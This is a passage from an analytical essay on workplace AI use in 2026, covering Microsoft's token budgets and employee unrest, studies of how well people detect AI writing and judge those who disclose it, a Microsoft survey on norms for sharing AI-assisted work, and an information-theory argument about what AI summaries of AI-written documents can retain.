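Agents also raised the bills, because they call a model over and over while they work. Constantin (2026) writes in *Tokenminimizing* that they had tripled companies' AI bills even as the price of a token collapsed. Microsoft made such costs more visible to its own customers from 1 June, when it began charging for GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, by the number of tokens used, as Foley (2026) reported in *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*. Other big employers were cutting back by then. AT&T limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, and Uber had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months. By late July, ABC News (2026) was describing tokenmaxxing, in *A flex in corporate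 America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades*, as a fad that had raised costs without a similar jump in productivity.

From July 2026, the start of its financial year, Microsoft set every division a token-spending target and let employees see their own totals. It has not published the targets. In August Jay Parikh, the executive vice president who runs Microsoft's CoreAI group, explained the new rules in an email to staff. "Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for," he wrote (quoted in Moore, 2026). He wanted people to focus on results that mattered to customers and the business. Microsoft also made GPT-5.6, a cheaper OpenAI model, the default for internal use. The news came from 404 Media, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets*.

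In IT Home's account of the email, Parikh insists that Microsoft is not slowing its move to become an "AI-first" company, and that the aim of the budgets is to get more out of each token rather than to use fewer. This is compatible with the 2025 memo, since a company can want everyone to use AI and still object to waste, such as ten agents left running all weekend. But employees who had spent a year hearing that they should use more AI may understandably have found the new message confusing. One of them asked why a company that had invested so heavily in AI was now telling its own staff to spend less on it, and what customers were supposed to do if even the company that hosts the infrastructure was worried about the bill.

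Microsoft also kept pressing staff to adopt AI. In July it announced job changes in its commercial and Xbox businesses, and wrote in *The latest in our company transformation* that it could now automate some everyday tasks, so employees had to keep learning new skills. It added that it could not help customers through the change "unless we're doing it ourselves". *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Nadella was still complaining in December that not every team had "got the memo" on AI.

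### The $28,000 month

TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* reported on 27 August that an employee in Customer and Partner Solutions, Microsoft's sales organisation, had spent $28,000 on AI in 28 days. Median spending was about $300 a month.

Both numbers come from a spreadsheet in which employees share their salaries, bonuses and stock awards, not from Microsoft's accounts. Somebody added a column for monthly AI spending in 2026. Nearly 600 workers in the United States contributed to the spreadsheet, and about 350 of them filled in that column. Microsoft employs more than 223,000 people, so the median covers fewer than one in 600 of them, all volunteers who reported their own figures. Heavy users may have been more likely to report their spending because they wanted to boast, or less likely because they were embarrassed. TechRadar, which took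 the figures from Gadget Review, treats the $28,000 as either an extreme case or a mistake.

Still, the spreadsheet gives a rough idea of where the money goes:

| Division | Median monthly AI spending | Heaviest user |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and Partner Solutions | $134 | $28,000 |
| Azure | $241 | not given |
| Experiences and Devices | $250 | not given |
| Cloud and AI | $325 | $15,000 |
| Microsoft AI | $490 | not given |
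| Security | $526 | $10,000 |
| CoreAI | $975 | $16,000 |

CoreAI, where Parikh works, has by far the highest median. The person with the $28,000 bill worked in the division with the lowest median, so a division's median is a poor guide to its highest bills.

It is also a poor guide to the total. If 175 of the 350 volunteers spent $300 or less, together they spent at most $52,500, which is less than two people like the top spender would. To control a bill like that, a finance director would start with a few dozen heavy users and leave the typical employee alone. Division budgets seem an imprecise way to do this, although letting people see their own spending may help.

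### The buyouts and the open letter

In late October 2026, Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees in the United States, Britain, Canada and India (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft buyouts*). The company describes the offer as a way to get "the right talent in the right places" rather than a cut in headcount (John, 2026, *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers*).

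On 6 November the New York Times published a report on how employees had taken the news. Vibes' *Speed at all costs* (2026) summarises the report, but the summary was written by Claude, an AI model prompted by Jukka Niiranen, and the page warns that automated research can be wrong. According to the summary, the Times had seen a memo about a reduced stock award. One reason given was that the employee had not consistently shown speed and a willingness to experiment, including with AI. The Times also relied on six anonymous employees, some of whom complained of small raises and expected to take over the work of those who left.

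If the summary is accurate, the stock award is the best evidence so far that reluctance to use AI has cost a Microsoft employee money. But this is one case, and AI was only part of the reason for the decision. Microsoft might reply that it was judging a general unwillingness to try new things, which employers have always been free to count against employees.

The same Times report drew attention to an open letter signed "concerned Microsoft workers" (Kerr, 2026, *Joyless and demoralizing*). The workers object to a "speed-at-all-costs" policy on AI and claim that "enforced adoption" is making morale, work and products worse. According to Kanchwala, in *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'*, they write that Microsoft pushes them to use AI in almost every part of their jobs, often with little training and no reason beyond speed. They also describe an expensive cycle of learning new tools,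 correcting poor AI output and withdrawing features that don't work well. They want a say in how the company builds and uses AI, and an end to rewards or reprimands tied to AI use. Their other complaints include data centres and Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli military.

These allegations are anonymous. The 2025 memo, the token budgets and the buyout offer are on record and make some of the letter plausible. The memo supports the claim that reviews take account of AI use in at least one division, but it doesn't show that managers across the company punish people who decline to use AI. Vibes found no independent source on the quality of training, and the public record doesn't settle whether AI has made Microsoft's products worse. The letter may well be right about its writers' own teams, but because it invites unhappy colleagues to join, it can't show how common their experience is.

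Microsoft has conceded part of the complaint about morale. Amy Coleman, its chief people officer, acknowledged in a memo that many employees had shared feelings of "uncertainty and pressure as the work evolves", and promised more openness. CXM's *Microsoft’s Internal Survey Data Reveals Deterioration in Manager Support* reports that the company's own data also showed declining support from managers. Microsoft's policy asks managers to judge AI use as a whole, but a manager with little time for the team is more likely to reward whatever is easiest to see.

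### Whether the mandates produced Roslansky's document

Any link between these events and Roslansky's post is uncertain. He published it in the same month as Parikh's email and also worried about expense, but the sender of the document may not have worked at Microsoft. Even a sender who did may have belonged to a team that took no interest in AI use, or may have generated the document just to finish work sooner.

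The token bills don't strengthen the connection, because most of the money was probably spent on code. Parikh's email was about GitHub Copilot, and so is the dashboard that Microsoft announced for customers in July, which lets managers track AI spending and usage (Microsoft, 2026). ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’* links GitHub's pricing change to the growing use of agents, which cost far more to run. These sources don't break down Microsoft's internal bill, but a rough calculation also suggests that most of it was for code.

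A five-page report has about 2,500 words, or some 3,300 tokens, which cost ten cents to generate at an assumed price of $30 per million tokens. With ten times as many tokens, to cover the files the model reads and the drafts it discards, the report costs about a dollar. Someone who used AI for nothing else would have to generate 300 reports a month to reach the median monthly spending in the spreadsheet, and 28,000 to reach the highest.

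So a token budget will do very little about slop. A useless report adds a dollar to the division's bill, or less with a cheaper default model. The readers' lost time costs the company far more, but token budgets don't include it. The sender might even think the report was good value per token.

Pressure to use AI at all is a more likely cause. A worker who needs to look like an AI user can generate one report a week, which uses hardly any tokens. So the 2025 memo is more relevant to Roslansky's complaint than the $28,000 bill, even though Liuson was writing about a division that makes programming tools. The open letter's description of people fixing poor AI output also fits, but it could equally refer to code.

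To test whether considering AI use in reviews leads to more useless documents, Microsoft could have its teams start doing so at different times. Researchers could then compare each team's documents before and after the change with those of teams that had not yet made it. The company already has records of when people create and edit documents, which Dillon and colleagues used in the Copilot trial. Some of the extra documents might be useful, so readers would also need to rate a sample, without knowing which teams it came from, on whether each document contained anything they needed. If the number of documents rose and the ratings fell only where reviews had changed, the reviews would be the likely cause. If the same thing happened on every team, the convenience of the tools would be a better explanation.

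Taking a reward away would be just as informative. Amazon could check whether token use fell in June, after it closed KiroRank. If it fell and the amount of finished work did not, much of the lost use was probably padding. Microsoft could run the same test on documents if it accepted the demand in the open letter to stop tying AI use to rewards. An anonymous survey would be cheaper and could start immediately. It could ask people why they generated the last document they sent and whether they would have written it without AI. Roslansky could also ask these questions of the person who sent him his document.

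## How readers recognise AI writing and what they ask of the sender

Roslansky called the document he received "clearly" AI-generated but didn't say how he could tell. He was probably right, since he must have seen a lot of AI text in his job and presumably had some idea how the sender usually writes. Many readers feel just as sure with much less evidence. Their guesses can still harm a colleague, because people think less of a sender they suspect of using AI, and often think no better of one who admits it.

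### How well people spot AI text

In most experiments, people do little better than chance at recognising AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. Of the 24 results on written text, only two were clearly better than chance. When the text was something readers normally use to judge its author, such as an application essay or a scientific manuscript, they were right 58% of the time, and they often thought the AI version was better.

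The review slightly understates how well readers recognise AI writing. Ramos based each margin of error on the number of readers, not the number of texts they judged, so a study with few readers could hardly ever show that they beat chance. Two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course identified AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet even they don't count as clearly better than guessing by this method.

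People who frequently use AI for writing are much better at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine freelancers to read press articles, half by journalists and half by AI, and to explain each verdict. The four who didn't use AI for writing flagged 56.7% of the AI articles but also 51.7% of the human ones, and still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. In the first round, the five who used it frequently caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Over the whole experiment, the majority vote of these five was wrong on one of the 300 articles, though they received no training or feedback.

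Individually, the five readers were less reliable than their vote. One caught 86.7% of the articles by GPT-4o, but only 16.7% of those by a newer model, o1-Pro, and none after the researchers asked o1-Pro to sound more human. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles in one batch. The researchers found one excellent reader among the first five they hired, then looked for four more with a similar background. Their results show how good people can get, and the average heavy user may be much worse.

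Those AI articles came entirely from a model, but many office documents are harder to judge because a person wrote a draft and AI improved it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models refine six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Each of 214 people read one original post and three refined ones, and later judged whether a person had written each without AI. They recognised 43% of the refined posts as AI and suspected AI in 22% of the originals. Asking the models not to sound like AI didn't help, since readers spotted 44.6% of those posts, against 38.7% after a plain request to refine.

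Joos and colleagues describe the overall accuracy of 49% as near chance. But readers could also answer "don't know", and they were about twice as likely to suspect a refined post as an original. So they did notice a difference, though their suspicion was weak evidence for accusing anyone.

How much a hunch is worth also depends on how common AI documents are. Let p be the share of documents that AI wrote, h the share of AI documents that a reader flags, and f the share of human documents that the same reader flags by mistake. Then:

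chance that a flagged document is AI = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

If AI wrote 30% of the documents in an inbox, a document flagged by one of Russell's inexperienced readers would have a 32% chance of being AI-written, so the flag would be almost useless. For a document flagged by an experienced reader, the chance would be 91%. But if AI wrote only 5% of the documents, 45% of the experienced reader's flags would be wrong. Few people learn their own error rate at work, because nobody tells them which AI documents they mistook for a colleague's writing.

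A reader who suspects that AI wrote a text can now ask an AI model to check. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and a short prompt, with no web access. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. Pangram, a commercial detector, did equally well. (One of the researchers works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind.) The advice never to trust detection software is out of date for documents written entirely by AI.

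Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could tell who had come up with a document's ideas, which is closer to Roslansky's complaint. The ideas and the prose can have different sources, as when a person writes out a model's ideas by hand or a model writes up a person's. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas correctly 97% of the time, but it caught only 81% of the cases where AI prose expressed human ideas. Some of those cases were very hard because the researchers counted any text that had passed through a model as AI prose, including one set in which the AI had changed only about 2% of the words. The collection included essays, peer reviews, news and fiction but apparently no office memos. Identifying the source of an idea also doesn't show whether the idea is good.

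### False accusations and what style can show

People who agree that a text "sounds like AI" may have opposite reasons. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 74 students in Vermont, over 90% of whom thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something. Some looked for flowery words and others for plain ones, and some took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI while others took the absence of mistakes as one. The researchers also collected 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on suspect pages. The students' most common complaint was that AI text was neutral and lacked opinions, while the editors' was that it was promotional and too enthusiastic.

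Both groups seem to have flagged writing that didn't suit the occasion. It is odd for a friend to answer a personal question in a neutral tone, and an effusive encyclopedia article is odd too. In an office, a five-page paper with headings might arouse suspicion if it answered a casual question.

However, people may also write in unexpected ways because they are new to the company, nervous, or working in a second language. Autistic people are also at risk of having their writing mistaken for AI's, as the title of *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) suggests. Older detection software made similar mistakes. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test of 14 detectors that were 96% accurate on human writing but only 76% accurate on human writing that had been machine-translated into English. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a 2024 survey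 in which two-thirds of American teachers said they used such tools regularly.

An accusation of using AI can also be a put-down. Morgenstern and colleagues showed the students a short exchange in which one person dismisses the other's careful answer with "this feels very chatgpt". Some students took this as a comment on the other person's attitude, not on who had written the text. A manager who calls a report AI slop may likewise just mean that it is bland.

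Readers may notice differences that researchers have not measured. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that detection software would scan the result. When 251 judges compared the pieces in pairs, they chose the warned writer's piece as the human one 54% of the time, although the two sets looked the same on every feature Tabach measured. Perhaps the warned writers took more care, but with so few writers, the small difference could come from one or two people who happened to write well.

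Stock phrases and a familiar layout are fair evidence that a model produced some of the wording, especially for a reader who uses AI a lot, but they are much weaker evidence of how much work the sender did. One sender might spend a morning checking the figures and then let AI write them up in its usual style, while another might copy out an AI answer in their own words without checking anything. A reader who judges by style would trust the second sender over the first. Roslansky's main complaint was that the document brought no new thinking to the idea. He only had to know the subject to judge that, and the complaint would be just as fair if a person had written every word.

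### What suspicion and disclosure cost the sender

Jessica Reif, a doctoral researcher at Duke University, became interested in attitudes to AI users after talking to employees who hesitated to use AI at work. They were worried about what colleagues would think rather than about the quality of its output, according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

They had reason to worry. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 people, having registered their plans in advance. In one, employees predicted how others would see them if they got help from AI or from some other source. With AI, they expected to look less competent, less diligent and lazier. In another, 1,215 people rated employees who had used AI, had found help elsewhere or had worked unaided, and they marked the AI users down on all three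 counts. People dislike AI help more than help in general, since they judged AI users more harshly than those who asked a colleague or used other software, according to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, in *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*

In an earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), Reif and her co-authors reported that the penalty also affected hiring. In a task with real incentives, people who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire those who did. The penalty may therefore shrink in an office where everyone uses AI, and it may never have been large at Microsoft, at least for merely using AI.

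In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of code and varied only the account of how a colleague had written it. Reviewers who believed the colleague had used AI rated that person's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Recipients of workslop also trusted its senders less, but they were thinking of work they considered bad, while the engineers had all reviewed the same code.

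According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people mind AI much more in personal messages than in code or scheduling, because it suggests that the sender doesn't care. They still mind when the sender admits to using it. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that people also give less help to co-workers who work with AI, because they come to see them as dependent on it.

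In 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. *The Fabricated Front* cites the paper as evidence that disclosure may damage trust instead of restoring it.

Other experiments give more mixed results. Joos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and Yang, in which labelling text as AI-generated had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found it. They also describe a 2019 experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Readers distrusted the profiles they took for AI writing when they thought the set mixed human and AI writing, but not when they believed AI had written every profile. Most offices today have such a mixture. If everyone used AI and said so, the penalty might fade, but the first people to say so could still face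 it.

The LinkedIn experiment used no labels, and AI refinement changed trust by only 0.016 points on a five-point scale. Readers rated posts higher when the researchers had told the model to add a new idea than when it had only refined the post, although no human author had supplied or checked that idea. Readers seem to penalise AI when they learn of it or suspect it, but otherwise don't notice what it did.

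This creates an awkward choice for senders. Readers often want to know whether AI was involved, but a sender who tells them loses some trust for certain, while one who keeps quiet loses it only if the reader becomes suspicious. Let D be the trust lost by telling, C the trust lost by getting caught, and q the chance of getting caught. Hiding AI use pays when:

q × C < D

At the 43% detection rate from the LinkedIn experiment, senders are better off hiding their AI use unless getting caught does them more than 2.3 times as much harm as disclosing it. But colleagues read more than one document, and the chance of sending five AI-refined documents without arousing suspicion is only about 6%, if readers judge each one independently. A sender who never uses AI would also have a 72% chance of being suspected at least once in five documents. The LinkedIn readers were strangers looking at short posts,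 so the real figures in an office will differ, but honest senders still can't count on colleagues to recognise that they are honest.

### What workers hide and what they protect

*The Fabricated Front* looks more closely at how workers handle this choice. It draws on 1,250 interviews in which Anthropic's AI interviewer asked 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists about using AI at work. The researchers used a language model to search the interviews for five things that AI can conceal from colleagues.

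Two of these concern a worker's identity. Voice is whether the words sound like the sender, and provenance is whether the sender can explain the work and vouch for it. The other three concern labour: how much effort the sender made, whether they were paying attention, and whether they were out of their depth. Voice came up in 62% of the interviews and provenance in 45%.

Workers resisted losing their voice or control of their work in 344 cases and accepted it in 464. Where AI concealed their labour, they resisted in 50 cases and accepted it in 822. On provenance, scientists resisted nine times as often as they accepted. One scientist checked every reference and found that the AI supplied quotations that didn't exist about half the time. By contrast, a software developer had AI "do all the work" on a project while appearing to lead it.

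The researchers counted any practice that allowed AI to hide someone's labour, so the 822 cases weren't all deceptions. They would include an employee who used AI to finish a report quickly and gave no thought to how it looked. The model's labels for provenance are also shaky, because they agreed only weakly with those of the two people who checked a sample of 50 interviews, but both people found the same overall split between identity and labour.

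On this evidence, simply requiring people to disclose AI use is the wrong rule. A sender can comply by adding "written with help from Copilot" and still hide whether the work took three hours or three minutes. *The Fabricated Front* argues that employers should instead specify which kinds of human involvement, such as attention or judgement, must stay open to inspection, and by whom. A client may need to know who will answer for a figure in an analyst's report. The analyst's manager may also need to know whether the analyst understood the figure, since a junior who uses AI to hide every gap in their knowledge won't get help with those gaps.

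### What colleagues at Microsoft ask of one another

The most detailed account of what readers want comes from Roslansky's company. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, researchers spent about an hour with each of 22 Microsoft employees, interviewing them about good and bad experiences with colleagues and AI tools. The interviewees also brought up what people owe one another when they pass on AI-supported work, so the researchers added an optional question to the survey that followed, asking what was good and bad professional practice "when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches you".

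The researchers invited 20,000 employees to take the survey in July and August 2026, around the time of Roslansky's post. They kept 1,534 responses, of which 991 included a usable answer to this question. Two of the researchers approved a list of themes, and the answers were sorted by three AI models, at least two of which had to agree. This produced 15 rules in four groups. The percentages are shares of the 991 answers, and one answer could count towards several rules.

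| When it applies | What respondents expected of the sender | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | Read the work and verify it | 630 | 63.6% |
| | Be able to judge it and answer for it | 216 | 21.8% |
| | Challenge the model instead of accepting its answer | 165 | 16.6% |
| | Take responsibility for the check, and check more when more is at stake | 87 | 8.8% |
| | Make it sound like you | 59 | 6.0% |
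| When sharing | Say that you used AI, and how much | 118 | 11.9% |
| | Say what you checked and what is still open | 48 | 4.8% |
| | Say how much thought went in, or how much you expect | 17 | 1.7% |
| If the sender skips these steps | Don't leave the checking and cutting to the reader | 187 | 18.9% |
| | Don't make the reader search for signs of care | 149 | 15.0% |
| | Don't use "please verify" as a substitute for checking | 14 | 1.4% |
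| Before using AI at all | Supply the context and fit the work to its audience | 96 | 9.7% |
| | Use AI to extend your contribution, within what you can judge | 48 | 4.8% |
| | Protect confidential material and use approved tools | 32 | 3.2% |
| | Don't automate relationships or use AI to profile colleagues | 58 | 5.9% |

By far the most common demand was that senders read their own documents. That means checking a report's claims and figures against the sources, or running the code. One respondent asked of unreviewed work, "If they didn't take the time to read it, why should I?" Roslansky reacted similarly when he handed the document to his own AI.

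216 respondents wanted the sender to understand the work and be able to defend it, not just to have read it. By that standard, "the AI wrote that part" is not an acceptable answer to a question. One respondent wrote a document, and a colleague had AI summarise it and then asked the respondent whether the summary was correct. Others complained of colleagues who treated the model as an authority. A respondent with legal expertise was insulted when a colleague used an AI legal analysis to argue with them.

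Some respondents wanted a named person to check the work and sign it off. They didn't count a second pass by AI as a review, particularly if the recipient could have run it themselves. They expected more checking when a mistake could do more harm, so a contract needs more than a lunch invitation.

Respondents mentioned reading and verification about five times as often as disclosure. The question was open-ended, so those who didn't mention disclosure did not necessarily oppose it. But the gap suggests that a company whose only rule is "say if you used AI" would not address the main complaint. The 118 who asked for disclosure mostly wanted to know how carefully to read. One saw disclosure as no different from a colleague mentioning that they had googled the answer.

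More specific notes might be more useful, though fewer people asked for them. A sender could write that the sales figures match the ledger but the forecast is a guess, so the reader would know which part to check. One respondent suggested that senders call rough work a prototype, ask for an opinion, and list what they would check next. An interviewee wanted people who request work to be equally candid. A manager who expects six to eight hours of hard thinking should say so, since the employee may otherwise assume that an AI draft is enough.

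Another 50 respondents (5%) rejected special disclosure or saw the obligation differently. Some thought AI too ordinary to mention, and one considered it irresponsible *not* to use it. Others blamed employers that require or reward AI use. One said that everyone puts their work into AI, and "I do too, because they tell me to". This is one employee's account, but it supports the open letter's claim about pressure to use AI.

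The 187 respondents who said that skipped checking moved work to the reader were describing the burden discussed earlier. Of the 149 who searched for signs of care, 73 complained about output that nobody had reviewed, and 76 treated stock phrasing or formatting as a sign that nobody had reviewed the text. The second group has weaker evidence, because a sender can check every fact in a document without changing its style. Another respondent had the opposite worry, that a polished draft's "confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics".

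Only 14 respondents complained about "please verify" labels, but their objection is a good one. A sender who marks a document as AI-generated and asks the reader to check its accuracy has met a simple disclosure rule, but the reader still has to do all the work of checking. One respondent felt that such colleagues were "subcontracting the work to ME". These labels take a few seconds to add, and a strict disclosure policy would probably produce a great many of them.

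The last group of rules begins with the sender telling the model about the project, the customer and the audience before asking it to write. Respondents blamed the sender for generic output because they expected this preparation. They welcomed AI when it helped someone explain an idea more clearly or contribute outside their usual field, provided that person could judge the result. They were less tolerant of AI in personal messages, such as a note to a retiring colleague. One respondent feared that one AI would write messages and another would answer them, a loop like the one Roslansky described, but with email instead of documents.

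Some of the rules conflict. While 118 respondents wanted to be told about AI use, some of the 59 who wanted the work to sound like its sender thought that good use of AI should leave no trace. A sender who rewrites everything in their own voice satisfies the second group but can more easily deceive the first. The researchers recommend that teams agree on disclosure norms and that employers deal with any penalties people face for following them.

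All the respondents worked for Microsoft, as do six of the nine researchers. Only about a tenth of those invited responded, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to do so. Most respondents used AI several times a day, so these aren't the complaints of people who avoid it. Microsoft has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much its own employees dislike receiving AI work. But a survey at a hospital or a small law firm might produce a different list, with confidentiality much nearer the top.

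The study records what people say they want but did not test any of the 15 rules. The disclosure experiments come closest, but they measured what people thought of the sender, not how long a document took to read or whether anyone caught its mistakes. They also tested simply admitting AI use more than the specific notes that some Microsoft employees asked for. Such notes might do less damage to people's opinion of the sender. A 2024 paper by Altay and Gilardi, listed in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), reports that people distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assume AI did everything. A sender who explains which parts AI wrote and which figures a person checked would at least correct that assumption.

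The Microsoft researchers propose attaching a short handoff summary to each document. It would list who is accountable, what AI contributed, what somebody checked, any open questions, and what the reader needs to do next. It would also show whether the document is a rough draft or ready to use. They suggest AI could draft this summary for the sender to confirm and complete, but a sender who hasn't read the document may not read the summary either.

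## What is left when AI summarises a document AI wrote

Roslansky had his AI summarise a document he had already recognised as AI-written, and he found no new thinking in the summary. If the sender only typed a prompt, the document can't contain more of the sender's thinking than the prompt did, and a summary of it can't add any.

### From 40 words to 1,500, then down to 80

Suppose Tom, who manages customer support, types this 40-word prompt into a chatbot:

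> Write a strategy paper on opening our Leeds support desk at weekends. Tickets from Saturday take until Wednesday to clear. I think two people on a rota would be enough, but I haven't costed it or asked the team yet.

The chatbot returns 1,500 words, with a page on rising customer expectations, a table of risks and a rollout in three phases. Tom sends it unedited to Priya, the head of operations. She recognises the style, asks her own AI for a summary, and gets 80 words:

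> The paper recommends extending the Leeds support desk to weekends to improve customer satisfaction and reduce backlogs. A two-person rota will provide enough cover. Benefits include faster response times, better retention and a stronger competitive position. Risks include staff fatigue and higher operating costs, which clear communication can mitigate. The paper proposes a three-phase rollout, starting with a pilot, and suggests tracking response times, ticket volumes and staff feedback. Next steps are to secure stakeholder support and confirm a budget.

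Tom contributed four things, and this is what happened to each:

| Tom's contribution | Prompt (40 words) | Document (1,500 words) | Summary (80 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the desk at weekends | Present | Present | Present |
| Saturday's tickets take until Wednesday | Present | Present, once, on the second page | Only "reduce backlogs" |
| Two people would be enough | A guess | A recommendation | A fact |
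| No costing, and the team doesn't know | Present | Missing | Missing |
| Reading time at 240 words a minute | 10 seconds | 6 minutes 15 seconds | 20 seconds |

The summary is twice as long as the prompt and contains less of what Tom thinks. Even if the document had kept every word of the prompt, the other 1,460 words, or 97% of the total, would have come from the chatbot. The most useful thing Tom could have told Priya was that he hadn't done the costing, because then she would have known what to ask for. Instead she reads about confirming a budget and may assume somebody has drafted one.

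A good model might well have kept Tom's caveat, and if it hadn't, a careful sender would have put it back. The example shows how a caveat can be lost, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

### Why the prompt sets the limit

A chatbot that has only Tom's prompt can't recover what he left out of it. It can only guess what else he thinks from the prompt. Priya's AI is one step further from Tom's thinking, since it has only the document.

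Information theory has a measure for this. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X. The unit is the bit, and one bit settles one yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. Let T be the sender's thinking before writing anything, P the prompt, D the document and S the summary. If T reaches the reader only through P, then D, then S:

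I(T;S) ≤ I(T;D) ≤ I(T;P)

This is the data processing inequality. It holds when each step depends on the sender's thinking only through the step before. The chatbot's training and the randomness in its wording don't break that condition, because neither depends on what Tom thinks.

Suppose Priya has four questions about Tom's view and considers both answers to each equally likely. Does he want weekends or late evenings? Does Saturday's backlog last until Monday or Wednesday? Does he want two people or four? Has he costed it? The prompt settles all four, so I(T;P) is 4 bits. The document settles the first three, so I(T;D) is 3 bits, provided the chatbot would have left out costing whether or not Tom had done it. The summary settles only weekends or evenings and the number of people, so I(T;S) is 2 bits.

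The inequality doesn't require any information to be lost. A document that quoted the prompt in full would keep all 4 bits. A better model can get closer to that limit but can't exceed it. If Tom also knows that Leeds tried weekend opening three years ago and lost half its staff, but leaves that out of the prompt, no model can work it out from what he typed.

So the prompt may be more useful to the reader than the document. Priya could read Tom's 40 words in ten seconds, see that he was guessing, and tell him to work out the cost and talk to his team. She could also generate 1,500 words on weekend support herself if she still wanted them.

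Few people will want to send their prompts. A prompt can run to thirty messages or include confidential files. Some would be embarrassing: if the whole prompt was "write a strategy paper on weekend support", the reader would see that the sender gave the AI only a topic. But Tom could get the same benefit by sending his four points as a short email.

### When the document is still worth having

Besides Tom's thinking, Priya may want some fact about the world that she doesn't know, W, such as the rules on rest days for weekend staff. The prompt contains nothing about W, but the chatbot may have learned the rules in training or be able to look them up, so I(W;D) can be greater than I(W;P). Priya can therefore learn something even though the inequality still holds for T. She could have asked an AI about rest days herself, but she might not have thought of the question.

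The chatbot might even have a good idea that neither of them had. Under the inequality, that idea doesn't count as part of Tom's thinking, which is correct, but a company that needs a solution may not care whose idea it was. Roslansky would presumably have complained less if his document had contained such an idea.

If Tom edits the generated text, for example by deleting the section on competitive position and adding what happened three years ago, the document can contain more of his thinking than the prompt did. Choosing the best of three drafts has a similar, smaller effect. An assistant that can read his inbox, as Copilot in Outlook can, has this effect too, because his emails become part of the input. The argument therefore applies much more to a generated document than to an AI-assisted one.

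The inequality also doesn't measure time saved. Suppose Tom had worked on the proposal for a month and written all 1,500 words himself. An 80-word summary would still contain less of his thinking than the proposal, but it might be all Priya needed to decide whether to read on. A summary can save time without adding anything, and that is normally why people ask for one. If Roslansky's document had no new thinking in it, a faithful summary couldn't have any either, and his AI may have summarised it perfectly.

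Bits also don't measure whether a reader ends up believing something true. Priya could discount "will provide sufficient cover" if she knew that chatbots tend to restate guesses as certainties, but a reader who takes it at face value is worse off than one who never read the document.

### How accurate a single summary is

The inequality doesn't specify how much real models lose. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined the kind of change that turned Tom's guess into a fact. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models had written of 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles, and checked whether each summary broadened the original conclusion. They counted three kinds of broadening: dropping the limits on whom a finding covered, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description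 into a recommendation.

In one case, researchers had found that a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. The model's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broadened conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries.

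Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broadened conclusion, compared with simply asking for a summary. Claude models were an exception to the general pattern of broadening conclusions, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

These results come from older models, and Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of them in March 2025. They also applied a strict standard, counting a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as broadening even where the wider claim was true. Still, a manager who reads only summaries would be wise to check the original wherever a summary makes a confident claim.

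### What repeated rewriting does

Documents at work often go through more than two steps. For example, one person pastes a summary into a briefing, another shortens the briefing for the board, and the board's secretary has AI write the minutes. The best-known experiments on such chains used older and much weaker models than today's.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested small models by having them translate short English texts into another language and back again, up to 100 times. The study used 150 texts each from news articles, book summaries and film scripts, and a stronger model checked the statements in each new version against the original. One text, translated through Thai, was originally about a lorry driver fined because a load of slabs fell from the lorry and wrote off a passing car. By the hundredth round, the text described a small car receiving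 $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a large rock, and it also mentioned an explosion.

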